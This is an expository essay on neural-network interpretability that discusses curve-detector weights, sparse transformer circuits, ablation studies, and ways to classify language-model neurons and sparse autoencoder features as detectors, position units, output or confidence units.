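Before the ReLU, a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, plus a constant. If researchers know what the earlier neurons detect, they can use the weights to explain why the neuron fires.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for the curve detectors, which get most of their input from detectors of lines and simpler curves. The layer is convolutional, so a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each curve detector. For an earlier neuron with a similar orientation, the large positive weights in this grid form a curve. The curve detector's activation therefore rises with each point along its preferred curve where the outline runs in the right direction. Earlier neurons for the opposite orientation have negative weights.

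A simplified version has five points along the curve, a weight of 1 for the right direction at each point, a weight of −1 for the opposite curve, and a constant of −2:

| Image | Weighted sum | Activation before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred curve | 5 | 3 |
| Straight line that matches at two points | 2 | 0 |
| Opposite curve | −5 | −7 |

Cammarata found the same order when he labelled images by hand. The agreement is useful because the weights and the labels are separate kinds of evidence.

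If 3b:379 detected clocks, one would expect it to have large positive weights from neurons that detect full circles, clock hands or numerals. Olah and colleagues found no sign that anything other than curves makes it fire, but they acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Each curve detector has thousands of weights, so many small ones could together produce a noticeable activation. The diagrams also simplify the network slightly by combining two steps of calculation and ignoring a ReLU between them.

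A unit's weights can expose a pattern that its label leaves out. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in a later layer that combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The network spreads the car information over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. The weights of one of these neurons would show the connection to cars even if the images that activated it most were all of dogs.

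The line-to-curve construction also appears in a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from InceptionV1's. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found sparse features for lines that combine into a curve feature.

#### A hand-built replacement

One way to test an explanation is to build a network from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, using only their understanding of how lines combine into curves. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, its neurons responded approximately like those in the original network. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the hand-built network has about 50,000 weights, and the person who set them did not look at the original network while doing so.

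Building the neurons by hand is much harder than finding a plausible explanation for existing weights. It shows that the described method is enough to detect drawn curves, but not that the original uses only this method, because two different networks can respond similarly to the same drawings. Shah notes that the replacement, unlike the original, can't handle varied colours and textures. Much of the difficulty of finding curves in photographs comes from colour and texture. A stricter test would put the hand-built neurons into InceptionV1 in place of the originals and measure how often its classifications change.

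Reading weights is hard when neurons are polysemantic. If two connected neurons each respond to five patterns, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. This is one reason researchers have tried training networks with far fewer weights.

### When the detector is a circuit

Sometimes no single unit does the detecting. A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same kind, so a model that writes Python has to detect which kind opened the string, perhaps many tokens earlier.

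*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) studied how small language models do this. The researchers, working at OpenAI, trained the models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for a circuit, a set of units and the connections between them that together perform the task.

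The circuit for quotation marks works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron has a positive activation on both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It uses the first neuron's activation to decide where to look and copies the second neuron's activation from there. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

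Neither neuron alone detects "this string needs a double mark". If single and double marks are equally common, the neuron that finds opening marks has perfect recall for double ones but only 50% precision. The other neuron separates the two kinds, but only at the opening mark, and the model needs the information later. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that connect them) and nine connections.

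#### Necessary and sufficient parts

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep as few nodes as possible while still performing the task. A node that was switched off kept its average activation over the training data. They usually required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. (Always giving 50% would produce a loss of 0.69.)

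They then tested the circuits in two ways. With only the circuit's nodes active, the model still performed the task, so the circuit was sufficient. With only the circuit's nodes switched off, performance fell severely, so the circuit was necessary. Researchers need both tests, because each combination of results has a different explanation:

| Only these parts active | Only these parts removed | Likely explanation |
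|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | These parts do the task |
| Works | Works | Other parts can do it too |
| Fails | Fails | The task needs these parts and others |
| Fails | Works | The task does not need these parts |

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example of the third row, a circuit that was necessary but not sufficient. The circuit was in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and alone it did hardly better than a random set of features of the same size. Adding the most active 3% to 4% of the other features nearly restored normal performance, but adding other features did not help when a random set replaced the circuit.

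Fixing a node at its average activation is a fairly lenient test of whether it is irrelevant. A node that contributes the same amount to every answer appears irrelevant, because its average preserves that contribution. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from a random input and swaps activations that supposedly have the same meaning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test.

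A popular alternative is to swap activations between two inputs that need different answers. This can miss parts of a circuit that have the same activation on both inputs. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to track the type of a variable, and both inputs in each pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations would therefore miss the part that copies the name.

#### Predicting mistakes

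An explanation of a circuit is more convincing if it predicts mistakes that nobody has seen yet. Another circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. The weights show that the model calculates one unit's activation by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Strictly speaking, the unit therefore measures the density of open brackets, although it seems to detect how deeply the list is nested.

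In short lists, depth and density go together. Suppose the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15 (the numbers are invented):

| List | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |

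Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it on long nested lists. They could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability made mistakes on long lists too. If the unit had been tested only on short lists, it would have looked like a detector of nesting depth.

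It is unclear how far this approach will extend. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Some nodes respond to only one pattern during the task but respond to other patterns in the wider training data, so a node's part in a circuit doesn't prove that it is a detector in general. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, but that this is not true of ordinary models.

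Researchers can also combine pruning with synthetic inputs. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removed many of the connections leading to a circle detector in an image network, then tested the detector again with arcs of different radii and angles. Comparing the detector's responses before and after pruning shows which ones the remaining connections can produce.

### The dispute over ablation

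A unit's weights and its responses to synthetic inputs can show what it detects, but the network might not use the unit. Ablation tests whether the network uses it, and researchers disagreed about the results for several years.

In their 2018 paper on single directions, Morcos and colleagues ablated units in networks that classified digits, small photographs and ImageNet images. They compared the damage from ablating each unit with the unit's class selectivity (CCMAS) and found that selective units were not especially important. Gale and colleagues report that Morcos's group concluded that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

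In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed units one at a time from networks trained on large image collections. They confirmed that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, and that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy drops. But accuracy on particular classes sometimes fell considerably, and selectivity predicted these drops well.

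#### Overall accuracy and accuracy by class

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Suppose a network recognises 1,000 equally common classes (the losses are invented):

| Ablated unit | Loss on one class | Loss on each other class | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that matters for one class | 50 points | 0 | 0.05 points |
| General-purpose unit | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

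The general-purpose unit is ten times as important as the detector when measured by overall accuracy, but the detector is 100 times as important when measured by accuracy on buses. A researcher who wants to make the network smaller should use overall accuracy, while one who wants to know whether a unit helps to recognise buses should use accuracy on buses.

This explanation works less well for networks with few classes. Morcos and colleagues' networks for digits and small photographs had only ten classes each, so losing 50 points of accuracy on one class would have lowered overall accuracy by 5 points. In those networks, the most selective units probably had little effect even on their own class, perhaps because other units carried the same information.

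When losses are measured for each of 1,000 classes, the largest will be large partly by luck. Suppose each class has 50 test images, and ablating a unit makes an average of one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right in each class, at random. The class with the largest loss would have about five fewer correct answers, a drop of 10 percentage points, even though the unit has no particular connection to that class. Measuring that class's loss again on held-out images avoids this problem.

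#### Removing the most important units for a class

The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues removed several units at once from a VGG-16 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. For each scene, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on that scene fell without them. These are the results for ski resorts, where guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%:

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for ski resorts | Overall accuracy |
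|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

These 20 units are nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts, and without them the network does little better than guessing. Removing just the top four lowered balanced accuracy to 64.0%.

However, overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and ski resorts alone can account for at most 0.27 points of that if the scenes are equally common. Accuracy on other scenes must therefore have fallen too, as expected if some of the units detect things like snow that appear in several kinds of scene.

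The ranking also selects units by their effect on a class, regardless of what they detect. To test a unit labelled "snow", researchers should choose it by that label and, before removing it, predict which scenes the network will classify less accurately. A real snow detector should matter for ski resorts and glaciers, while a unit that detects bright, white areas might matter just as much for hospital rooms.

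Bau and colleagues tried a more direct version of this test on a network that generates pictures of scenes. When they switched small sets of units on or off, objects appeared or disappeared, and the rest of the picture adapted. These units produce objects instead of detecting them, but the changed pictures make it easy to check whether a unit's label is right.

#### Training networks with less selectivity

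A network may rely on selective units only because training happened to produce them. Leavitt and Morcos, in their 2020 paper on selectivity, tested whether networks need such units at all. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. In a ResNet trained on small photographs in ten classes, a negative α reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. In another ResNet, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by over 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy.

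So networks can classify images well with very little class selectivity, which agrees with the earlier finding that a rotated AlexNet layer works almost as well as the original. But ordinary networks may still rely on their selective units, even though networks trained with the penalty learn to work without them. The penalty also applies only to selectivity for whole classes, so it may spare detectors of parts that several classes share, such as wheels.

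#### What an ablation result means

A unit can be an excellent detector even if removing it changes nothing. Another unit may carry the same information, in which case removing both should hurt performance, or the network may not use the information for the task being measured. A large effect doesn't prove that a unit is a detector either, because removing a general-purpose unit can make almost every answer worse.

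Ablating a unit may hurt performance only on lamp images even if the unit isn't a lamp detector. Setting a unit's activation to zero changes nothing on inputs where it is already zero, so ablating a unit that fires only on lamps can affect only lamp images, whatever the unit contributes there. The same would be true of a unit that detects warm light in a dataset where only lamps give warm light.

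Ablating a unit on constructed inputs can help show whether the network uses it to detect lamps or the warm light that often accompanies them. A researcher can make four pictures of the same room, with and without a lamp and with and without warm light, then ablate the unit on each. If the network uses the unit to detect lamps, its output should change for both pictures with a lamp. The change should also be in the expected direction, such as making "bedroom" less likely, and larger than the change from ablating other equally active units.

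## Telling detectors from other kinds of unit

A unit that is not a detector may still have an identifiable function. Some neurons in language models fire at certain positions whatever the text. Others mainly make particular next words more or less likely, or change the model's confidence. Their top examples can look like those of a detector. A neuron that makes years less likely as the next token, for instance, fires mostly right before years, so a researcher could easily mistake it for a year detector.

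To tell these units apart, researchers need to know both what makes a unit fire and what it does when it fires. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that list. A neuron has one set of weights for its input and another for its output:

activation = f(input weights · residual stream + constant)

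addition to the residual stream = activation × output weights

Here f is a ReLU or a similar function. Researchers say that a neuron "reads" with its input weights and "writes" with its output weights. A sparse feature reads with its encoder direction and writes with its decoder direction. Precision and recall describe only what a unit reads.

The embedding weights give each input token its starting list of numbers in the residual stream, and the unembedding weights turn the final list into a score for every possible next token. We can therefore estimate which tokens a unit makes more or less likely by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding weights.

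| Kind of unit | How often it fires | Activations | What predicts firing | Sign in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token or phrase detector | Usually rarely | Mostly low, occasionally very high | One token or phrase | Reads the token; often writes against it |
| Position unit | Varies | Often on in some ranges of positions and off in others | Position in the text | No clear link to particular tokens |
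| Promoting or suppressing unit | Varies | No typical shape | Often the likely next token | Writes strongly for or against a few related tokens |
| Confidence unit | Often on many tokens | No typical shape | How uncertain the prediction is | Large output weights, little effect on any one token |
| Widely active unit | On more than 10% of tokens | Rarely zero | Position, word type, topic or nothing known | Often writes against what it reads, or has an opposite partner |
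| Polysemantic unit | Varies | Often close to a normal distribution | Several unrelated patterns | Reads several unrelated features |

These are tendencies, and one unit can fit several rows.

### Token and phrase detectors

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that detect single tokens in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded activations on more than 5 million tokens and counted any activation above zero as firing. A neuron had to pass three steps:

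1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its firings.
2. Of these tokens, keep only those on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. The tokens that remain still account for at least 95% of its firings.

A neuron that passes has precision and recall of at least 95%, much stricter than Gale and colleagues' middle standard of 50%. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, or about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "title" with and without a capital letter. (Voita and colleagues left out the special token that marks the start of a text. Many neurons fire mostly on that token, so their precision over all tokens may be lower.)

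In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a sample of 20 million tokens. These "dead" neurons might still detect something rare. A neuron that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that reappear in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated most with its own over 100 million tokens. They averaged these correlations, subtracted the average for random mixtures of neurons, and called the neuron "universal" if the difference was above 0.5. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified.

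The most common universal neurons respond to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token (one might fire on whatever follows a comma), or to a part of speech or a topic. Many are near copies of one another. The model has 105 neurons that respond to the token that starts a text.

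Universal neurons usually have a negative activation before the function f and occasionally a very high one, which gives their activations high skewness and kurtosis. Other neurons are typically close to a normal distribution. One would expect this difference if universal neurons are mostly detectors, but the shape depends heavily on how rare the pattern is. For a perfect detector that is either on or off, with a base rate of p,

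kurtosis = 1 / (p × (1 − p)) − 3

At a base rate of 0.1% the kurtosis is about 998. At 20%, which might be right for nouns, it is 3.25, close to the normal distribution's 3. A perfect noun detector would therefore look unremarkable on this measure, while a neuron that fires on ten unrelated rare words would stand out. Kurtosis can help researchers find candidates, but they still have to count hits and false alarms.

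### Position units

Voita and colleagues noticed neurons that fire only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. To find all the neurons that depend on position, they calculated

mutual information = average over positions of [r × log(r/R) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r)/(1 − R))]

where r is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at that position, and R is its share of firings over all positions. The result is zero if the neuron fires equally often everywhere. They counted a neuron as positional if the result was above 0.05.

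This cutoff is easier to pass for neurons that fire often than for neurons that fire rarely. A neuron that fires on two thirds of tokens in the first half of each text and one third in the second half scores 0.057 with natural logarithms, so it passes, although the text also strongly influences when it fires. A neuron that always fires on the first five of 2,048 positions and never afterwards scores 0.017 and fails, although position completely determines when it fires.

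The clearest position neurons are active in certain ranges of positions and inactive everywhere else. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in one layer divide up all the positions between them. By the definition used here, these neurons are detectors whose pattern is a range of positions. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no neurons that switch on and off repeatedly along the text, and they seem to track absolute position less precisely.

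Position can also lead researchers to mislabel a neuron. A neuron that fires on the first 20 tokens will look like a title detector on any dataset where texts begin with their titles. Moving some titles to the middle of the text would reveal the mistake.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found sparse features that track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. To count, a feature needed an absolute rank correlation above 0.4 between that distance and the strength of its direction in the residual stream. The paragraph features did not respond to line breaks the researchers had inserted for formatting, which suggests that they track real paragraphs.

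### Units that promote or suppress tokens

To find units that affect particular next tokens, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding and looked at how the effects were distributed over the vocabulary. They describe three patterns:

- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a few related tokens, such as years from 1700 to 2050, and barely affects the rest. Its effects have high kurtosis and positive skewness.
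- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a few related tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis. Its effects have high kurtosis and negative skewness.
- A partition neuron raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest. One, for example, raises tokens that begin with a space. Its effects have high variance.

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons become much more common in the last layers. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the actual next token is one they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think that neurons that promote a group of tokens and neurons that suppress it give a more reliable estimate together than either kind would alone. The texts that most activate the two kinds would therefore be similar, so a researcher needs the output weights or an ablation to tell them apart.

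Sparse features can have the same role. Sun and colleagues found 114 features in layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B that mainly promote or suppress tokens starting with a particular letter. At least 90 of the 100 tokens that such a feature promotes most, or of the 100 it suppresses most, start with that letter. These features affect the first letter of the next token, whereas the letter features that Chanin and colleagues studied for absorption respond to the first letter of the current token. A feature that promotes or suppresses "r" tokens would probably have poor precision and recall as a detector of words starting with "r", even though the letter describes its effect very well.

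### Units that adjust confidence

In the last layer of one GPT-2 model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that ranked 15th out of 98,304 by the size of its weights but had the smallest variation in its direct effects on tokens. It seems strange for a neuron with such large weights to affect all tokens about equally.

The likely explanation is that the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding. When the neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding mostly ignores, the rescaling shrinks everything else. Suppose three possible next tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron doubles the size of the stream, the rescaled scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The tokens keep the same order, but the model is less confident.

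When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the model's predictions became more uncertain. Doing the same to another neuron, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, made them more certain. But in some cases raising the first neuron's activation reduced uncertainty, so this account is probably incomplete.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a second mechanism, in which some neurons move the model's predictions towards each token's overall frequency. When the model is unsure, common words therefore gain probability whatever the context.

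Sun and colleagues found sparse features that read largely from the directions the unembedding responds to least. Ablating one pair of them reduced prediction uncertainty, but the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Other features with the same pattern in their weights had almost no effect on uncertainty, so the weights alone are not enough to identify a confidence unit.

### Units active on a large share of inputs

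Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce features that fire rarely, but some features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun and colleagues called any feature that fires on more than 10% of tokens "dense" and tested whether dense features are an artifact of training the autoencoder. They removed the directions of all the dense features from a layer's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features had no such effect. The dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the language model itself.

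Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This makes sense for a quantity that can be above or below its average. A sparse autoencoder's features cannot have negative activations, so it takes two features to represent both sides. A feature that fires on 40% of tokens might simply mean that the quantity is above average. Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other gives a single number that may be easier to interpret than either feature.

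Many of the position, letter and confidence features described above are dense. In layer 25, letter features account for about 20% of the dense features, and features aligned with the directions that the unembedding ignores account for 40%. In early layers, some dense features fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8.

Sun and colleagues found no fixed meaning for some pairs of features in the middle layers. In one text, one feature of a pair fired on facts about casinos and the other on a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features fired on healthcare and a press conference. When the researchers strengthened one feature, the model's continuation moved towards the topic that the feature had marked in that text. A language model then judged which feature's examples each continuation resembled. For this pair, it found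 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. A label based on one text would therefore have low precision on others. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features may still represent some general property that is hard to name. They found an explanation for less than half of all dense features.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) lists seven neurons in a language model that fire on 79% to 91% of tokens and describes each one. The most active, at 91.4%, is described as responding to ordinals, lists and parallel structure. If such passages made up 10% of tokens, the neuron's precision as a detector of them could be at most 11%. For a neuron like this, the tokens where it does not fire may be more informative. Another of the seven fires on 88.4% of tokens but is silent at clause boundaries, so researchers could score its silences as a detector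 of those boundaries.

A unit that is nearly always active may still matter for a specific prediction. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies six neurons that a Llama model needs to predict the word "an". Keeping these six and another four that are "always on", while removing all the other neurons in the same layers, largely preserved the prediction.

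In the GPT-2 models, almost all of the most active neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, so they subtract what makes them fire. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons by how these two directions relate into "enrichment" neurons, which add more of what they read, "depletion" neurons, which remove it, and "orthogonal output" neurons, which write something unrelated. But depletion doesn't distinguish widely active neurons from detectors, because over 80% of the token detectors in OPT also write against the tokens that trigger them.

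### Polysemantic units

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examined 50 random neurons in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Fifty random sparse features were much easier to interpret.

A polysemantic unit and a general-purpose unit can both fail every test for a single pattern. One way to separate them is to count how many patterns it takes to account for 95% of a unit's firings, as Voita and colleagues did with tokens. If lamps account for 60% of firings and umbrellas for another 35%, the unit is polysemantic and two labels describe it. If a hundred patterns account for only half of the firings, it is better to call the unit general-purpose. (When the patterns fall in separate ranges of activation, each range can have its own label.)

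### The read and write projections

Counting firings takes a lot of data. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead use only the weights. For each sparse feature and each token in the vocabulary, they calculate

reading score = encoder direction · embedding of the token

writing score = decoder direction · unembedding of the token

The decoder direction is first rescaled as the model would rescale the residual stream. The reading score estimates which input tokens make the feature fire, and the writing score estimates which output tokens it makes more likely. One feature in Gemma-2-9B has its highest writing scores for "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

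Three metrics measure whether a feature's top tokens belong together:

- Spelling similarity is the average similarity between pairs of the top ten tokens, based on the number of letters that have to change to turn one into the other. "Freezer" and "freezing" score 0.63, and "cold" and "ice" score 0.
- Cosine similarity is the average similarity between the embeddings of the top ten tokens.
- Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread over the top 100 tokens. It is low when a few tokens dominate.

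A feature counts as "semantic" if it passes all three tests. For the writing scores, Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median score in a layer two thirds of the way through the model, then used the same cutoffs in every other layer. For the reading scores, they used an early layer instead. The spelling metric might exclude a feature for the twelve months, even though its meaning is obvious.

#### How the results change with depth

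In the two Gemma-2 models, the share of features with passing writing scores is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again at the end. The reading scores give a similar curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two curves cross. Almost no early features have passing writing scores, but over 50% do in the last layer. The share with passing reading scores is very high at the start and negligible after the first third of the network.

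The models differ because Gemma uses the same weights for the embedding and the unembedding, while Llama has separate ones. In Gemma, if a feature's encoder and decoder directions are similar, a feature that responds to "cold" will automatically also appear to predict "cold". The high writing scores in Gemma's early layers are therefore ambiguous. Llama's results suggest that early features mainly respond to input tokens and late features mainly affect output tokens.

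#### The model judge and the ablations

To check the classification, Liu and Deng showed a language model the top five tokens of each feature and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. In each layer tested, they used 1,000 features that passed all three metrics and 1,000 that failed all three. Cohen's kappa between the model's answers and the metrics averaged 0.83, which corresponds to agreement on about 91% of features. Agreement over all features would probably be lower, because the test left out those that passed only one or two metrics, which are the hardest to classify.

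Liu and Deng also ablated up to 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most. They compared each with a feature from the same layer that failed all three metrics, had a decoder direction of similar length and fired at the same position. Ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while ablating the other feature changed that token's score by about 0.02 to 0.13. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

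This comparison is biased towards the semantic feature, because the token is the one that feature's weights favour most, and nobody would expect the other feature to affect it. A fairer test would measure each feature's effect on its own top token. Liu and Deng's second measure is more convincing. Ablating semantic features also changed the whole distribution of next-token probabilities much more than ablating the others did, so semantic features seem to have larger effects on the immediate output.

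None of this tests whether a feature is a detector. Setting a feature to zero removes its output, so the result cannot confirm which inputs it reads, as Liu and Deng point out. The reading scores predict when a feature fires, but measuring precision and recall still requires running the model on labelled text.

The table of kinds is incomplete, because a feature can also write something that matches no token but affects attention. Liu and Deng found features that strongly influence where the next layer attends. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that effectively switch an attention head off by making it attend to the token that starts the text.

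### Input and output features in steering

The difference between reading and writing matters when researchers steer a model by strengthening a feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in two Gemma-2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature while the model processed "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list increased, adjusting for its rank.

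Two of their features show the contrast:

| Feature | Input score | Output score | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Primary" (layer 8) | 0.82 | 0.000005 | No useful effect, then "school school school" |
| "Hair" (layer 22) | 0 | 0.81 | Fluent text that mentions hair |

A researcher who chose features by their top examples would choose the "primary" feature and find that it hardly works. The "hair" feature, despite its input score of 0, may still fire reliably in contexts where "hair" is a likely next word, which this score doesn't measure.

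Choosing features by output score roughly doubled how often steered texts contained the intended words. On the *AxBench* benchmark, where sparse features had done badly, Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the published result. Part of that improvement came from differences in the test, because their features scored higher than the published result even without selection. In their own runs, selection raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another.

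### Kinds or points on a scale

All these categories depend on cutoffs that the researchers mostly chose for convenience. Gurnee and colleagues say there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. Liu and Deng plotted their three metrics for one layer and found smooth distributions, generally with one peak and no natural place for a cutoff.

Liu and Deng then repeated their analysis with cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For each setting, they calculated the share of features that passed in each layer and compared the order of the layers with the order at the 50th percentile. These are the average shares over all layers:

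| Percentile | Gemma-2-9B, writing | Llama-3.1-8B, writing | Gemma-2-2B, reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.5% | 33.4% | 48.8% |
| 40 | 33.7% | 25.8% | 32.2% |
| 50 | 25.6% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| 60 | 18.9% | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 75 | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Lowest rank correlation between layer orders | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

For the writing scores, changing the cutoff hardly changes the order of the layers, so the claim that semantic features are more common in Llama's late layers than in its early ones doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. The number of features counted as semantic does depend on it. With a different cutoff, the share in Gemma-2-9B could as easily have been half or a tenth as a quarter. For the reading scores in Gemma-2-2B, the order of the layers is also less stable.

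A distribution with one peak doesn't prove there is only one kind of feature. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the combined distribution has two peaks only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a score for sparse features that has two peaks in three language models. But that score is related to whether a feature also appears in another autoencoder, so the two groups may be features that recur and features that don't, rather than detectors and output units.

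In Arad and colleagues' results, the features look more like separate kinds, because most have a high input score or a high output score and only a few have both. Depth could explain much of this, since input scores are high mainly in early layers and output scores mainly in late ones. A better test would count the features in a single layer that have both high scores and compare that count with the number expected if the scores were independent. If 30% of the features in a layer had a high input score and 30% had a high output score, we would expect 9% to have both by chance. A much smaller share would suggest that the two roles exclude each other.

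For now, I think it is safer to treat the kinds of unit as regions on several scales. Researchers can still use the names if they give the cutoff and don't assume that each unit belongs to only one category.

### Working through a unit that reads and writes

Neuron 34220 in layer 5 of the largest OPT model is one of Voita and colleagues' token detectors:

| Sign | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
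| What predicts firing | Passes the 95% tests for "weather" and "Weather", with and without a space before the word | Token detector |
| How often it fires | Other tokens cause at most 5% of its firings | Not widely active or strongly polysemantic |
| Position | Fires on at least 95% of cases of each token across the dataset | Not mainly a position unit |
| Output weights, most positive | "Patterns", "conditions" | Promotes likely next words |
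| Output weights, most negative | "Weather" and its variants | Suppresses its own trigger |

The neuron is both a detector and an output unit. A reasonable label is "detects the word 'weather', promotes words that often follow it and suppresses 'weather' itself". "Weather detector" would be too broad, because the neuron hardly ever fires on other tokens and misses most of a passage about storms.

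The evidence for this label is stronger on when the neuron fires than on how it affects later words. Voita and colleagues measured the firing but inferred the effect from the weights. The neuron is also in an early layer, so dozens of later layers could change that effect. Ablating the neuron on texts that end in "weather" would show whether "patterns" and "conditions" become less likely.

A sparse feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.87, mostly because it responds to "contact" and its variants, and an output score of 0.22. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it, the model wrote "lenses" repeatedly, which is direct evidence that the feature promotes a word that often follows "contact". But its input score comes only from strongly activating examples, so its recall is unknown. It might fire on every "contact", or miss the word in phrases such as "contact details". Until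 someone counts those cases, the label "promotes 'lenses'" is better supported than "detects 'contact'".
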